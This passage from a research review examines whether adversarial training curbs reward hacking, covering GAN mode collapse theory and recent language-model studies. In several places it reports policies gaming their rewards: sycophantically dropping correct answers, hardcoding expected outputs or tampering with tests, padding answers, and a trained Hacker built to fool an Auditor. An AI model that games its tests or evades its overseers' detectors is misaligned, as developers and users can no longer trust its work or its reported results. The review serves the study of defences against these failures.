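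Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested a cycle of this kind in four simulations, including pandemic lockdowns and insulin dosing. They trained a policy on a flawed reward and collected preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy. The correction learned from these preferences mainly lowered the reward for whatever the original reward had overvalued. The preferences came from the simulations' true rewards, not from people. Within the label budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative.

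Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also proved that the repaired reward is unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The proof covers only the trained policy and the reference policy, and applies only once a further repair no longer changes the trained policy. It also assumes error-free preferences. In the insulin simulation, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse.

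### A higher barrier

These results support the general objection that a moving proxy is still a proxy. Suppose developers start with a set of tests, then add a reward model, a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning, and an adversary that looks for gaps in all three. Training still pushes the policy towards whatever the combined system scores highest, which may not be what the developers want. Each added checker makes cheats harder for the policy to find or less rewarding. But the optimisation problem has the same form, and the best available cheat is only harder to reach from honest work. A stronger optimiser may still reach it, and longer tasks with more tools offer more ways to do so.

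An adversary that improves along with the learner may not solve this problem. Extra computing power would strengthen both sides, but they don't have equal access to information. The learner can get a score for as many attempts as its developers can run. The scorer learns what people want from labels that people have to supply, and computing power can't replace missing labels. In the effort example, a scorer of any size could go on rewarding flattery if none of its evidence showed that flattery was worthless.

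The best reply is that developers can tolerate an objective that contains exploits if cheating remains harder or less rewarding than doing the job. A weight of 0.3 on flattery is wrong, but it works as long as a unit of effort produces less than about 3.3 points of flattery. If the model is getting better at flattery, the developers can collect new labels and lower the weight before it reaches that point. The labels may also generalise, since a scorer trained on people's rejections of a few kinds of flattery might detect other kinds.

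The outcome then depends on whether labels can reveal exploits faster than those exploits become easier for the learner. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that the robot move slowly is one version of this requirement. The reply is fairly convincing for a chatbot that flatters its users, because its developers can notice the habit and retrain it. It is much weaker if a single exploit could do lasting damage before anybody saw it, or if people couldn't recognise the exploit even when looking at it.

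### Adversary or fresh labels?

If fresh labels renew the barrier, developers might not need an adversary. They could periodically retrain the reward model on labels for the policy's latest answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this procedure, using a larger model's judgments in place of people's, as Gao and colleagues had done. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the larger model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it.

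Over-optimisation tended to shrink with each round. In the first round, the larger model's score turned negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at comparable distances. The gains flattened after about three rounds, however, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even though the reward model had improved. This is a problem for methods that train the policy and the reward model continuously, because the reward model may improve too late to undo what the policy learned from a worse version.

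Plain retraining evidently achieves a lot. It is also somewhat adversarial, since the policy's answers reveal the reward model errors it has just exploited. To find out what a deliberate search for errors adds, researchers need to compare it with plain retraining, using about the same number of labels.

*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) made such a comparison, with people as the adversaries. The models had to decide whether a statement follows from a given paragraph. One group of paid workers wrote statements without seeing a model. A second group earned a bonus for each statement that fooled a fixed model, and a third earned one for each statement that fooled a model the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements a round for 20 rounds, and separate workers checked the labels. The researchers then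 trained classifiers on each group's statements and tested them on about 1,000 new statements that experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

For the first four rounds, ordinary statements, written without a model, produced the best classifier. By the end, the classifier trained on statements written against the updated model made 26 percent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, and the classifier trained on statements written against the fixed model fell in between. The number of labels can't explain this, because after the checks removed doubtful examples, the group facing the updated model had 6,911 statements and the group without a model had 7,684. The statements written against the updated model were also more varied in their words and sentence structures, so in this case the search for errors had not narrowed the data.

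The experiment used only ten paragraphs, and the classifier was learning from correct labels, not exploiting a reward. The experiment also relied on human ingenuity, which a trained adversary may lack. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting data in this way, recommends mixing adversarial examples with ordinary ones, because adversarial examples alone misrepresent normal use. It also warns that each round is likely to cost more as models get harder to fool.

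Labels correct the scorer, and an adversary can make each label more informative. Suppose only one pair of answers in 100 would reveal that flattery is worthless, and the scorer needs 50 such pairs. Developers who label random pairs will need about 5,000 labels. If an adversary makes every second pair a revealing one, they will need 100. But if the labellers enjoy flattery and mark the flattering answer as better, the adversary's pairs will only teach the scorer to reward flattery sooner.

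## Generative adversarial networks and mode collapse

The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) uses a collection of real images as its ground truth, so labellers who enjoy flattery can't mislead it. It can also examine anything the generator produces, and the generator can't tamper with the scoring. If a learned adversary ever searches everywhere that the learner can exploit, as premise 2 requires, it should do so here. Yet GANs are notorious for mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the many kinds of output that its designers wanted. *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the example of a GAN that trains on handwritten digits and then draws only the digit 8. Even if every 8 is flawless, the generator has failed at its goal of matching the whole collection.

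### The training loop

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), who introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image x is real. For images, the loss L in the general formula for the contest becomes

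$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{noise}}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average. Training repeats two steps:

1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust D to raise V.
2. Draw new random numbers, and adjust G to lower V.

The generator never receives a real image. It learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients, which indicate which small changes to a generated image would make the discriminator more likely to classify it as real.

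Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images so confidently that V gives the generator G almost no guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to raise log D(G(z)) instead. This keeps the same equilibrium, although the game is no longer zero-sum.

### The ideal result

Let p_data(x) be how often an image x occurs in the real data, and p_g(x) how often the generator produces it. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible discriminator against a given generator is

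$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

An image that is equally common in both gets ½, and one that the generator produces four times too often gets 0.2. Putting D\* into V gives the generator's loss against a perfect discriminator:

$$C(G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The generator therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, −log 4, only by matching the data distribution exactly. At that point D\* is ½ everywhere, so it can't distinguish real samples from generated ones. Unlike most proxies, this worst-case objective has its only optimum at the real goal.

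The convergence proof mentioned earlier also comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, but the theory relies on several assumptions that fail in practice:

- The discriminator can represent any function, and the generator any distribution. Real networks have a limited number of parameters.
- The discriminator reaches its optimum before every change to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves adjusted it only once each time, because that was cheapest.
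- The averages in V cover every possible real image. Developers have a finite collection.
- Each update changes p_g directly and not, as in real training, through the networks' weights.

"Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which developers train the generator too much without updating the discriminator, and the generator turns too many different values of the random input z into the same image.

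### Four clusters

Suppose the real data are points on a map that form four equal clusters, in the north, east, south and west. The generator puts all its points in the north, where they match the real cluster perfectly. The north holds a quarter of the real points and all the generated ones, so the best discriminator returns 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 there. It returns 1 in the other three clusters, since every point in them is real.

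The generator now trains against these scores and can do much better by leaving the north. Ideally it would spread out over all four clusters, but the scores don't reward that. In practice, a discriminator's scores are never exactly equal, and if the east scores slightly higher than the south and west, the generator does best by moving everything there. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that the best response to any fixed discriminator is to produce only the point it rates most likely to be real. Each ordinary update moves the generator part of the way towards this collapse.

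Once the generator has moved, the discriminator retrains. Its score for the east falls to 0.2, and its score for the north returns to 1. The north score is correct, because every point there is now real, but it again rewards the generator for producing points there. The generator can therefore keep moving from cluster to cluster, scoring well against each discriminator in turn, without covering more than a quarter of the data.

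A perfect discriminator that responded instantly would remove the incentive to move. The generator's worst-case loss is the same in every cluster:

$$0.25\log 0.2+\log 0.8\approx -0.63$$

If the generator spread its points evenly, it would have a better loss, −log 4 ≈ −1.39. Moving east helps the generator only because the discriminator has not yet adapted.

Metz and colleagues saw the same behaviour in an experiment with eight clusters arranged in a circle. An ordinary GAN's output moved around the circle and never had a substantial share of its points in more than one cluster at a time.

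### A discriminator of limited size

Slow responses are not the only problem. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what even the best discriminator can enforce if it has only p parameters. They measured the difference between two distributions μ and ν by the largest gap that any discriminator in the available class 𝓕 can find between its average outputs on them:

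$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\left|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\right|$$

Now take m images at random from the real distribution μ, and imagine a generator that produces only those m images, each equally often. Call its distribution μ̂. In this simple version of the contest, there is a constant c such that

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{c\,p\,\log(Lp/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\hat\mu)\le\epsilon$$

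with probability at least 1 − e^(−p). L limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change when its parameters change. Roughly, p/ε² images are enough to bring every discriminator of that size within ε of failure, however many images the real distribution contains.

Opinion polls work for a similar reason. A random sample of a few thousand people gives nearly the same average answer as the whole country on any one question, and a somewhat larger sample does so on a long list of questions at once. Someone who saw only the average answers to those questions could not tell the sample from the country. A discriminator's parameters limit the tests it can apply to images, much as the list limits the questions in a poll. Training it on more real images doesn't add to those tests, and Arora and colleagues' proof still holds when the discriminator has many more real images.

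The numbers in the bound are less alarming than the principle. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, 100 million images would be enough for a generator to fool a discriminator with a million parameters at an ε of 0.1, and that is plenty of variety for most purposes. The theorem also shows only that such a generator exists, and training might never find it. However, far fewer images might also be enough.

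Such a state can even be an approximate equilibrium between the generator and the discriminator. Arora and colleagues proved that, if generators can produce any single image, a mixture of roughly p/ε² of them reaches an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator does little better than chance. So premise 4 can hold while the generator falls well short of the real distribution.

Arora and colleagues also show that, with enough training images, a generator that is hard to tell from the training data is also hard to tell from new real data, for any discriminator of that size. What the discriminator does enforce therefore carries over to unseen examples. They add that if the human visual system is also a network of moderate capacity, this may be enough to make individual images look real to people. If so, people looking at the images might not notice the missing variety either.

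### The birthday test

Nobody can look through hundreds of thousands of generated images to count how many are distinct. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from the birthday paradox. In a room of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is already above one half, even though there are 365 days to choose from. In general, if someone draws s items at random from N equally likely ones, the chance of at least one repeat is about

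$$1-e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

This equals one half when N ≈ 0.72s². Arora and Zhang used the rounder figure s². Their test has four steps:

1. Generate s images.
2. Have software pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find the s at which about half the batches contain a duplicate.

Arora and Zhang tested GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. With DCGAN, a standard design, a batch of about 400 generated faces had a 50 percent chance of containing a duplicate. This implies at most about 400² = 160,000 distinct faces, or 115,000 by the more exact formula, fewer than the number of training photographs. With 640 faces, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90 percent, which would imply about 89,000 distinct faces. Arora and Zhang note that most of us know several thousand people, and the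 only lookalikes among them are twins.

Variety was lower for some kinds of object. A GAN trained on small pictures in ten categories needed batches of 500 to produce duplicate ships, but only 50 to produce duplicate cars or frogs. Duplicates in a batch of 50 imply that the GAN could produce at most about 2,500 distinct cars, although the dataset has 6,000. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so the GAN was not just memorising the data.

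Arora and Zhang also varied only the size of the discriminator. The number of distinct faces the generator produced grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theory suggested. They called this a crude first test, but it is the most direct evidence that the discriminator's limits affected the generator's variety.

The birthday test can underestimate a generator's variety if some images are much more common than others. A generator that produced one face 10 percent of the time and otherwise never repeated itself would probably repeat that face within 20 images. Arora and Zhang reasonably count this as a failure too. The test also requires images sharp enough for a person to recognise duplicates, so they could not use it to compare GANs with an older method that produced blurry faces.

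One design, ALI, did better. Its batches had to contain about 1,000 faces before half of them included duplicates, which implies up to a million distinct faces. ALI also trains an encoder that turns images back into codes like those the generator starts from, and some researchers had hoped that this would prevent collapse. But Arora, Risteski and Zhang (2018) proved in *Do GANs learn the distribution?* that training objectives of this type cannot rule out severe collapse either.

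### Looking ahead and judging in batches

Metz and colleagues tried to fix the discriminator's slow response. Before each change to the generator, their "unrolled" training simulates the next K updates of the discriminator and scores the generator against the result. With θ for the generator's settings and φ for the discriminator's, the generator minimises

$$L_K(\theta,\phi)=L\big(\theta,\ \phi^K(\theta,\phi)\big)$$

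where φ^K is the discriminator after K simulated updates. When K is zero, this is ordinary training. As K grows, it approaches the true worst-case objective. The calculation also includes how the simulated discriminator would change if the generator moved, which simply giving the discriminator more training steps would leave out. On the map with four clusters, moving everything to the east no longer looks attractive, because the generator's loss already reflects the fall in the east's score that would follow.

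With ten simulated updates, the generator's samples in the eight-cluster experiment quickly spread out and matched the data. Metz and colleagues also used images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. When the discriminator was a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced an average of 31 combinations with ordinary training and 327 with ten simulated updates. When the discriminator was half the generator's size, the number rose from 628 to 817.

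Unrolling therefore helped most when the discriminator was weak, but even then the generator missed most combinations. Larger networks covered all 1,000 without unrolling. Each simulated update also adds computation to every training step. And because the simulated discriminator has the same number of parameters as the real one, simulating more updates doesn't remove the limit that Arora and colleagues found.

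Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that an ordinary discriminator judges each image separately, so its feedback doesn't push the generator to make its images less alike. After a collapse, identical images get identical corrections and all change in the same way. Their remedy, minibatch discrimination, also shows the discriminator how close each image is to the others in its batch.

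The four clusters show why this helps. Two real points fall in the same cluster a quarter of the time, and four do so only one time in 64, but a collapsed generator's points always share a cluster. A discriminator that receives four points at once can therefore detect the collapse easily. Moving from the north cluster to the east doesn't help the generator, because its points still share a cluster. Training against collapse in one cluster would therefore also discourage collapse in the others, which is the kind of carry-over that premise 3 requires.

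Later designs used the same idea. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) gives the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary. In PacGAN, the discriminator judges several images jointly, and *ComGAN* (2023) reports a proof that larger groups penalise collapse more strongly.

However, a batch reveals only the repetition within it. If a generator can produce 160,000 distinct faces and the discriminator receives 64 at a time, the birthday formula shows that only about 1.3 percent of batches would contain a duplicate. A discriminator that relied on duplicates would detect no problem in the rest, even though the generator could never produce most human faces.

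### Does collapse persist?

GANs are typically no longer the first choice for generating data, partly because of mode collapse, according to *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025). Many image generators now use diffusion, which trains a network to turn noise into an image gradually and needs no adversary. But adversarial training is still useful for producing an image in a single step. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) made it much more stable by encouraging the generator to learn one particular mapping from noise to images.

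*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging recent result. It replaces the usual loss with one that scores each generated image relative to a real one. Under the usual loss, a generator can move all its images just past a single boundary between "real" and "fake". The relative loss in effect keeps a boundary near every real image, so it penalises a generator that leaves out part of the data. With the same measures to stabilise training, the generator covered 693 of the 1,000 digit combinations under the usual loss and all 1,000 under the relative loss.

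Other designs had come close on this test. Huang and colleagues list 992 combinations for PacGAN and 940 for StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator. They also cite an earlier result where measuring variation across the batch raised coverage only from 857 to 881. On photographs, their own GAN covered more of the data than earlier GANs did, and about as much as diffusion models or slightly less.

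A GAN can produce every kind of image but with little variety within each kind. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained GANs on points arranged in a ring. A GAN with a standard stabilising penalty scored 0.95 out of 1 for recall, which measures whether the generator can reach each part of the data, but only 0.37 for coverage, which is more sensitive to points bunching together. The relative loss didn't solve this in their simple tests either.

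Their remedy trains an extra network to work out which random numbers produced each image. This is impossible if many inputs give the same output, so training pushes the generator to keep its outputs distinct. On small photographs, this raised coverage from 0.64 to 0.73 without changing recall. The benefit almost vanished when they trained with randomly altered copies of the images, a common technique that raised coverage to 0.78 by itself. They believe this technique only masks the collapse, but it may have actually reduced it, since they measured coverage on the original, unaltered data.

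Researchers can also miss collapse because the standard measure for comparing image generators, Fréchet inception distance (FID), combines realism and variety in one number. In *One Pass Is Not Enough*, Esmaeilzadeh, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues (2026) found that the GAN StyleGAN-XL had a slightly better (lower) FID than the diffusion model EDM, 1.86 against 1.96. But its recall, which measures variety, was only 0.47, compared with 0.62 for EDM. They still describe collapse as the central concern with adversarial training, though they note that diffusion models also lose variety when developers compress them to run in fewer steps.

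FID is also a weak proxy because it compares images using the internal features of a network trained to classify photographs, and StyleGAN-XL's discriminator contains a network trained on the same photographs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that such discriminators improve a generator's FID without making its images look better to people. In this case, the adversary helps the generator exploit the measure that researchers use to evaluate it.

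### The differences a judge can detect

If no available discriminator can distinguish two generators' outputs, both generators get the same score, so training does not favor the one with more variety. Premise 2 therefore fails for ordinary GANs, even with real images as ground truth.

But the premise only requires a judge that can detect the differences the learner can produce. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai et al., 2018) showed that GANs can in principle learn the real distribution from a manageable amount of data if the discriminators are good at telling apart the outputs of the class of generators they face. Designers who know what a generator can do may be able to choose a suitable discriminator. This is much harder for a language model that can write and run code, because nobody can list everything it might do.

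Some gaps are easier to predict. Many reward models score one answer at a time, just as an ordinary discriminator scores one image at a time, so their scores don't reflect repetition across answers. If a thousand people each ask a chatbot for a story idea and all get the same good one, each answer may still deserve its high score.

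## Reward models and auditors trained against the policy

A GAN's generator is rewarded only by the discriminator's score, but developers of a language model usually already have a reward, such as a reward model's score, and want to stop the policy from exploiting it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained adversaries for this purpose and compared the results with training on the same reward without an adversary. These experiments are the most direct tests of the 2016 proposal. They differ in when the adversary learns and in how they identify high-scoring answers that are actually bad.

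### A discriminator for live music

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used the method closest to a GAN. Their model plays chords while a person plays a melody, and it must choose each chord before the matching note arrives. It first learned to imitate written songs and was then trained with reinforcement learning. Much of the reward came from networks trained to recognise whether a melody and a series of chords fit together. A few simple chords go with almost any tune, so the policy could earn a high reward by repeating them. One musician who tried a model trained this way complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

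The remedy adds a discriminator to the training loop:

1. The policy accompanies a batch of melodies.
2. The discriminator reads only the chords and estimates the probability D that they come from a real song.
3. The policy receives the old reward plus a bonus of −log(1 − D), and training adjusts it to earn more of both.
4. At some steps, the discriminator also trains, with chords from real songs as positive examples and the policy's latest chords as negative ones.

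The ground truth is a collection of about 23,000 pop and folk tunes with chords. Realistic chords unrelated to the melody would pass the discriminator but receive little reward from the networks that compare chords with melody.

As in a GAN, a discriminator that learns too fast gives the policy no guidance, so Wu and colleagues slowed it down. For the first 200 policy updates, they updated the discriminator once every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average bonus over the last three updates was above 1. Chords earn a bonus of 1 when D is about 0.63, so this roughly meant updating the discriminator only when it rated the policy's chords as more likely real than not. Over 1,000 policy updates, they updated the discriminator 67 times, including 27 times after the first 200 policy updates.

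On test melodies, reinforcement learning without the discriminator raised the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord from 37 to 48 percent, but it cut the effective number of distinct chord patterns, a measure of variety, from 29.5 to 20.8. With the discriminator, the chords matched 50 percent of the time and variety recovered to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of real songs. The two runs differed only in the discriminator's bonus, so the difference in results can be attributed to it. Wu and colleagues also had 12 experienced musicians play with the model, and the musicians rated it above an earlier system for speed of adaptation and for their own sense of control. These ratings are weaker evidence for the discriminator, because the earlier system had also trained on fewer songs and lacked a term that encourages varied choices.

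The reward also included four fixed rules, against invalid sequences, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often. When Wu and colleagues removed all four, the policy began to produce sequences that were not valid music, such as ones that broke the pattern marking where a chord starts and how long it lasts. A discriminator should easily recognise such sequences, since no real song contains them. But its bonus can't fall below zero, so complete rejection only removes the bonus, and the policy may have gained more from other parts of the reward. Restoring only the rule against invalid sequences was enough to make the music valid again. So even when an adversary can detect an exploit, the penalty has to be large enough to outweigh what the policy gains from it.

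### Updating the reward model with the policy

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, kept retraining the reward model while a small language model learned to solve mathematics problems. Each problem came with a reference answer that served as ground truth, and a simple program compared it with the final answer extracted from each solution. When this checker accepted a solution, the solution was correct 96 percent of the time, but it accepted only 63 percent of correct solutions because it rejected unfamiliar formats. The reward model, which reads the whole solution alongside the reference answer, is more flexible and classified 89.4 percent of test solutions correctly, compared with 79.9 percent for the checker.

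Each step of Cooper's training works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. The reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards solutions that score above the average for their problem.
3. The checker picks out a solution that it accepts as correct.
4. A second language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.
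5. Training adjusts the reward model to widen the gap between its scores for the two versions.

With R for the reward model's score, the loss in the last step is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(\text{correct})-R(\text{wrong})\big)$$

where σ converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the wrong version scores higher and close to zero when the correct version is far ahead.

Hong and colleagues compared Cooper with training against the same reward model left fixed. With the fixed model, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 math problems, fell from 58 percent to below 52 percent after about step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0. By the end, accuracy was 29.7 percent. With Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05 percent.

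A third run, which used only the checker as its reward, averaged 57.5 percent across five sets of problems, compared with 58.0 for Cooper. The checker is a static objective, and the policy did not learn to exploit it. Almost all the improvement over the fixed reward model was therefore available without adaptation, from the ground truth that Cooper also relied on. This weakens the evidence for an objective that responds to the learner. Cooper may help more where a checker covers only part of a task, but these experiments did not test that.

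Cooper's updates also don't search for exploits. The wrong solutions in its training pairs are altered copies of correct ones, rather than wrong solutions from the policy that the reward model had scored highly. Cooper may work because the correct solutions come from the current policy, so the reward model keeps training on text like the policy's current output.

The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test rose only from 89.4 percent at the start to around 89.7 percent during training, so a reward model that led to collapse was almost as accurate as one that didn't. Accuracy on ordinary solutions is a poor guide to accuracy on the rare solutions that a policy will find if it optimises hard enough.

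### The Hacker and the Auditor

Cooper has no component dedicated to finding exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a Hacker to find exploits and an Auditor to recognise them. The reward model stays frozen. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's internal activity just before the final score. This activity can differ between an honest answer and an exploit even when both get the same score.

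Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to question x, and A the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine. In the first stage, the Hacker, which starts as a copy of an ordinary language model, trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)+\lambda\log A\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{Hacker}\,\|\,\text{original model})$$

The first term favours any answer with a high reward, and the second penalises answers that the Auditor is likely to detect. With λ at 0.5, as in the experiments, an answer loses about 0.05 if the Auditor gives it a 90 percent probability of being genuine and about 1.15 if that probability is 10 percent. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, keeps the Hacker from producing gibberish.

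The Auditor trains on examples of both kinds to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{genuine}}[\log A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{exploits}}[\log(1-A)]$$

plus a term that encourages it to represent answers of the same kind similarly. This is the discriminator's task in a GAN, except that the second group has to contain exploits and not just anything the Hacker writes.

The genuine examples are answers that people preferred in the original training data, which Beigi and colleagues also checked with measures specific to each task. To find exploits among the Hacker's answers, they used the score

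$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

G measures how far the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the answer people preferred. C measures how closely two directions in the reward model's internal activity match. One runs from the answer people rejected to the one they preferred, and the other runs from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If they match, C is 1 and S is zero. An answer therefore counts as a likely exploit if its reward is well above the preferred answer's and the two directions differ.

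No person judges the Hacker's answers, so the ground truth comes mainly from the existing preference data. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that align with the preferences in that data or that come from faults in it. The Auditor might therefore fail to flag flattery if the labellers had preferred flattering answers.

Several measures keep the adversarial training from breaking down. As in the music study, the Auditor trains at a fixed rate at first and later only while the Hacker's answers are fooling it. The Hacker trains against a slowly changing average of the Auditor's past settings. A replay buffer stores up to 1,000 of the Hacker's earlier answers that the Auditor failed to recognise, and drops them once the Auditor identifies them easily. The Auditor trains on a mixture of these and new answers so that it keeps recognising old exploits, an approach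 related to fictitious play in game theory. A buffer of 250 answers gave clearly worse results than one of 1,000, and a buffer of 2,000 was hardly better.

In the second stage, the Hacker has done its work, and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=R(x,y)\,A^{\gamma}$$

The exponent γ sets how sharply the reward drops as the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine falls. On a test set of high-reward answers, this estimate averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ at 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

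One set of experiments measured sycophancy, here the tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 34.1 percent before reinforcement learning, 67.6 percent after ordinary training and 36.4 percent after training with the Auditor. Another set measured code gaming, in which a model writes the expected outputs directly into its program or tampers with the tests. That rate was 3.8 percent before training, 56.9 percent after ordinary training and 18.4 percent with the Auditor. The Auditor therefore prevented about 93 percent of the increase in sycophancy and 73 percent of the increase in gaming, but gaming was still almost five times as common as before training. The model trained with the Auditor solved 38.4 percent of held-out coding tasks, slightly more than the 37.1 percent after ordinary training.

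Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor during the second stage. They reason that a detector trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it can withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training, and that freezing it keeps the reward stable. But the policy then faces a static objective, so the experiment supports searching for exploits before training, not changing the objective in response to the policy. Wang and colleagues warn that any detector used as a training signal comes under optimisation pressure. Here the policy can earn more reward by raising the Auditor's estimate, so it is in effect a new attacker. Some of the remaining gaming may come from answers that the Auditor failed to detect.

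Beigi and colleagues also tested how well a defence against one exploit works against others (premise 3). Ordinary training had produced answers averaging 347 tokens. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut this to 178, close to the 162 achieved by an Auditor trained on length itself. But it reduced code gaming (tampering with tests) only from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while an Auditor trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6 percent. Sycophancy and padding apparently leave similar traces in the reward model, different from the trace code gaming leaves.

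Exploitation also spread between tasks. The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, although nothing had rewarded the Hacker for agreeing with users.

### Finding exploits without new labels

An earlier method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to attack a reward model (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*). The attacker learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly but that are probably poor, judging by disagreement among several reward models. The researchers added these answers to the reward model's training data as examples of bad work, then trained the policy against the improved reward model. This made training more stable and produced better policies, but took about three times the usual computation.

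The method uses disagreement between reward models in place of ground truth, so it works only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two reward models each overrate 10 percent of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, both will overrate only 1 percent of bad answers, and disagreement will expose most errors. But if both learned from the same biased labels, they may overrate the same answers, and the attacker will get no reward for finding them. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an exploit that works on every reward model.

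Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoided this problem by using changes that nobody needs to judge. Inserting an unrelated sentence into an answer, or scrambling some of its letters, should not improve it. During the reward model's training, they altered each answer y to get a new version y′ and added the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ R(y')-R(y)\big)^2$$

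which is zero unless the altered version scores higher. Some alterations were random, while others used the reward model's own gradients to find the word changes most likely to raise the score. All of this took place before the policy trained, and the reward model then stayed fixed.

To test the result, they edited answers that people had rejected to try to make them outscore the preferred ones. Attacks guided by gradients succeeded 95.3 percent of the time against an ordinary reward model and 64.7 percent against the hardened one, which had trained on attacks of that type. The hardened model had not trained on attacks in which a language model proposes replacement words that fit the context, and those still succeeded 97.0 percent of the time, compared with 99.3 percent against the ordinary model. In terms of premise 3, the training made this unfamiliar attack require more edits, 83 on average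 compared with 49, but rarely stopped it.

The benefit to the policy was modest. A language model judge preferred answers from a policy trained against the hardened reward model 46.3 percent of the time, and those from a policy trained against the ordinary one 42.6 percent of the time. The gap was a little wider when training penalised drift from the original model more heavily. The edits also resemble only some of what a policy might do. A reward model that ignores stray sentences can still give a high score to a fluent, confident and wrong answer, since no rule about edits identifies it as worse.

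### Penalties written during training

In counselling and story writing, no program can check whether an answer is good. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used a language model as the adversary in these two tasks, and let it change the reward while the policy trained. The original reward comes from a model of human preferences, which for counselling are those of clinical psychologists. The rest of the method has three parts:

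- Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, written in ordinary language.
- A smaller language model checks every new answer against the current list. Each match costs the policy 0.5 points.
- A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

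The reward at step t is therefore

$$r_t(x,y)=R(x,y)-0.5\times(\text{number of current penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

People's preferences still anchor the reward, but the decision that a habit is undesirable rests with the language model that writes the penalties.

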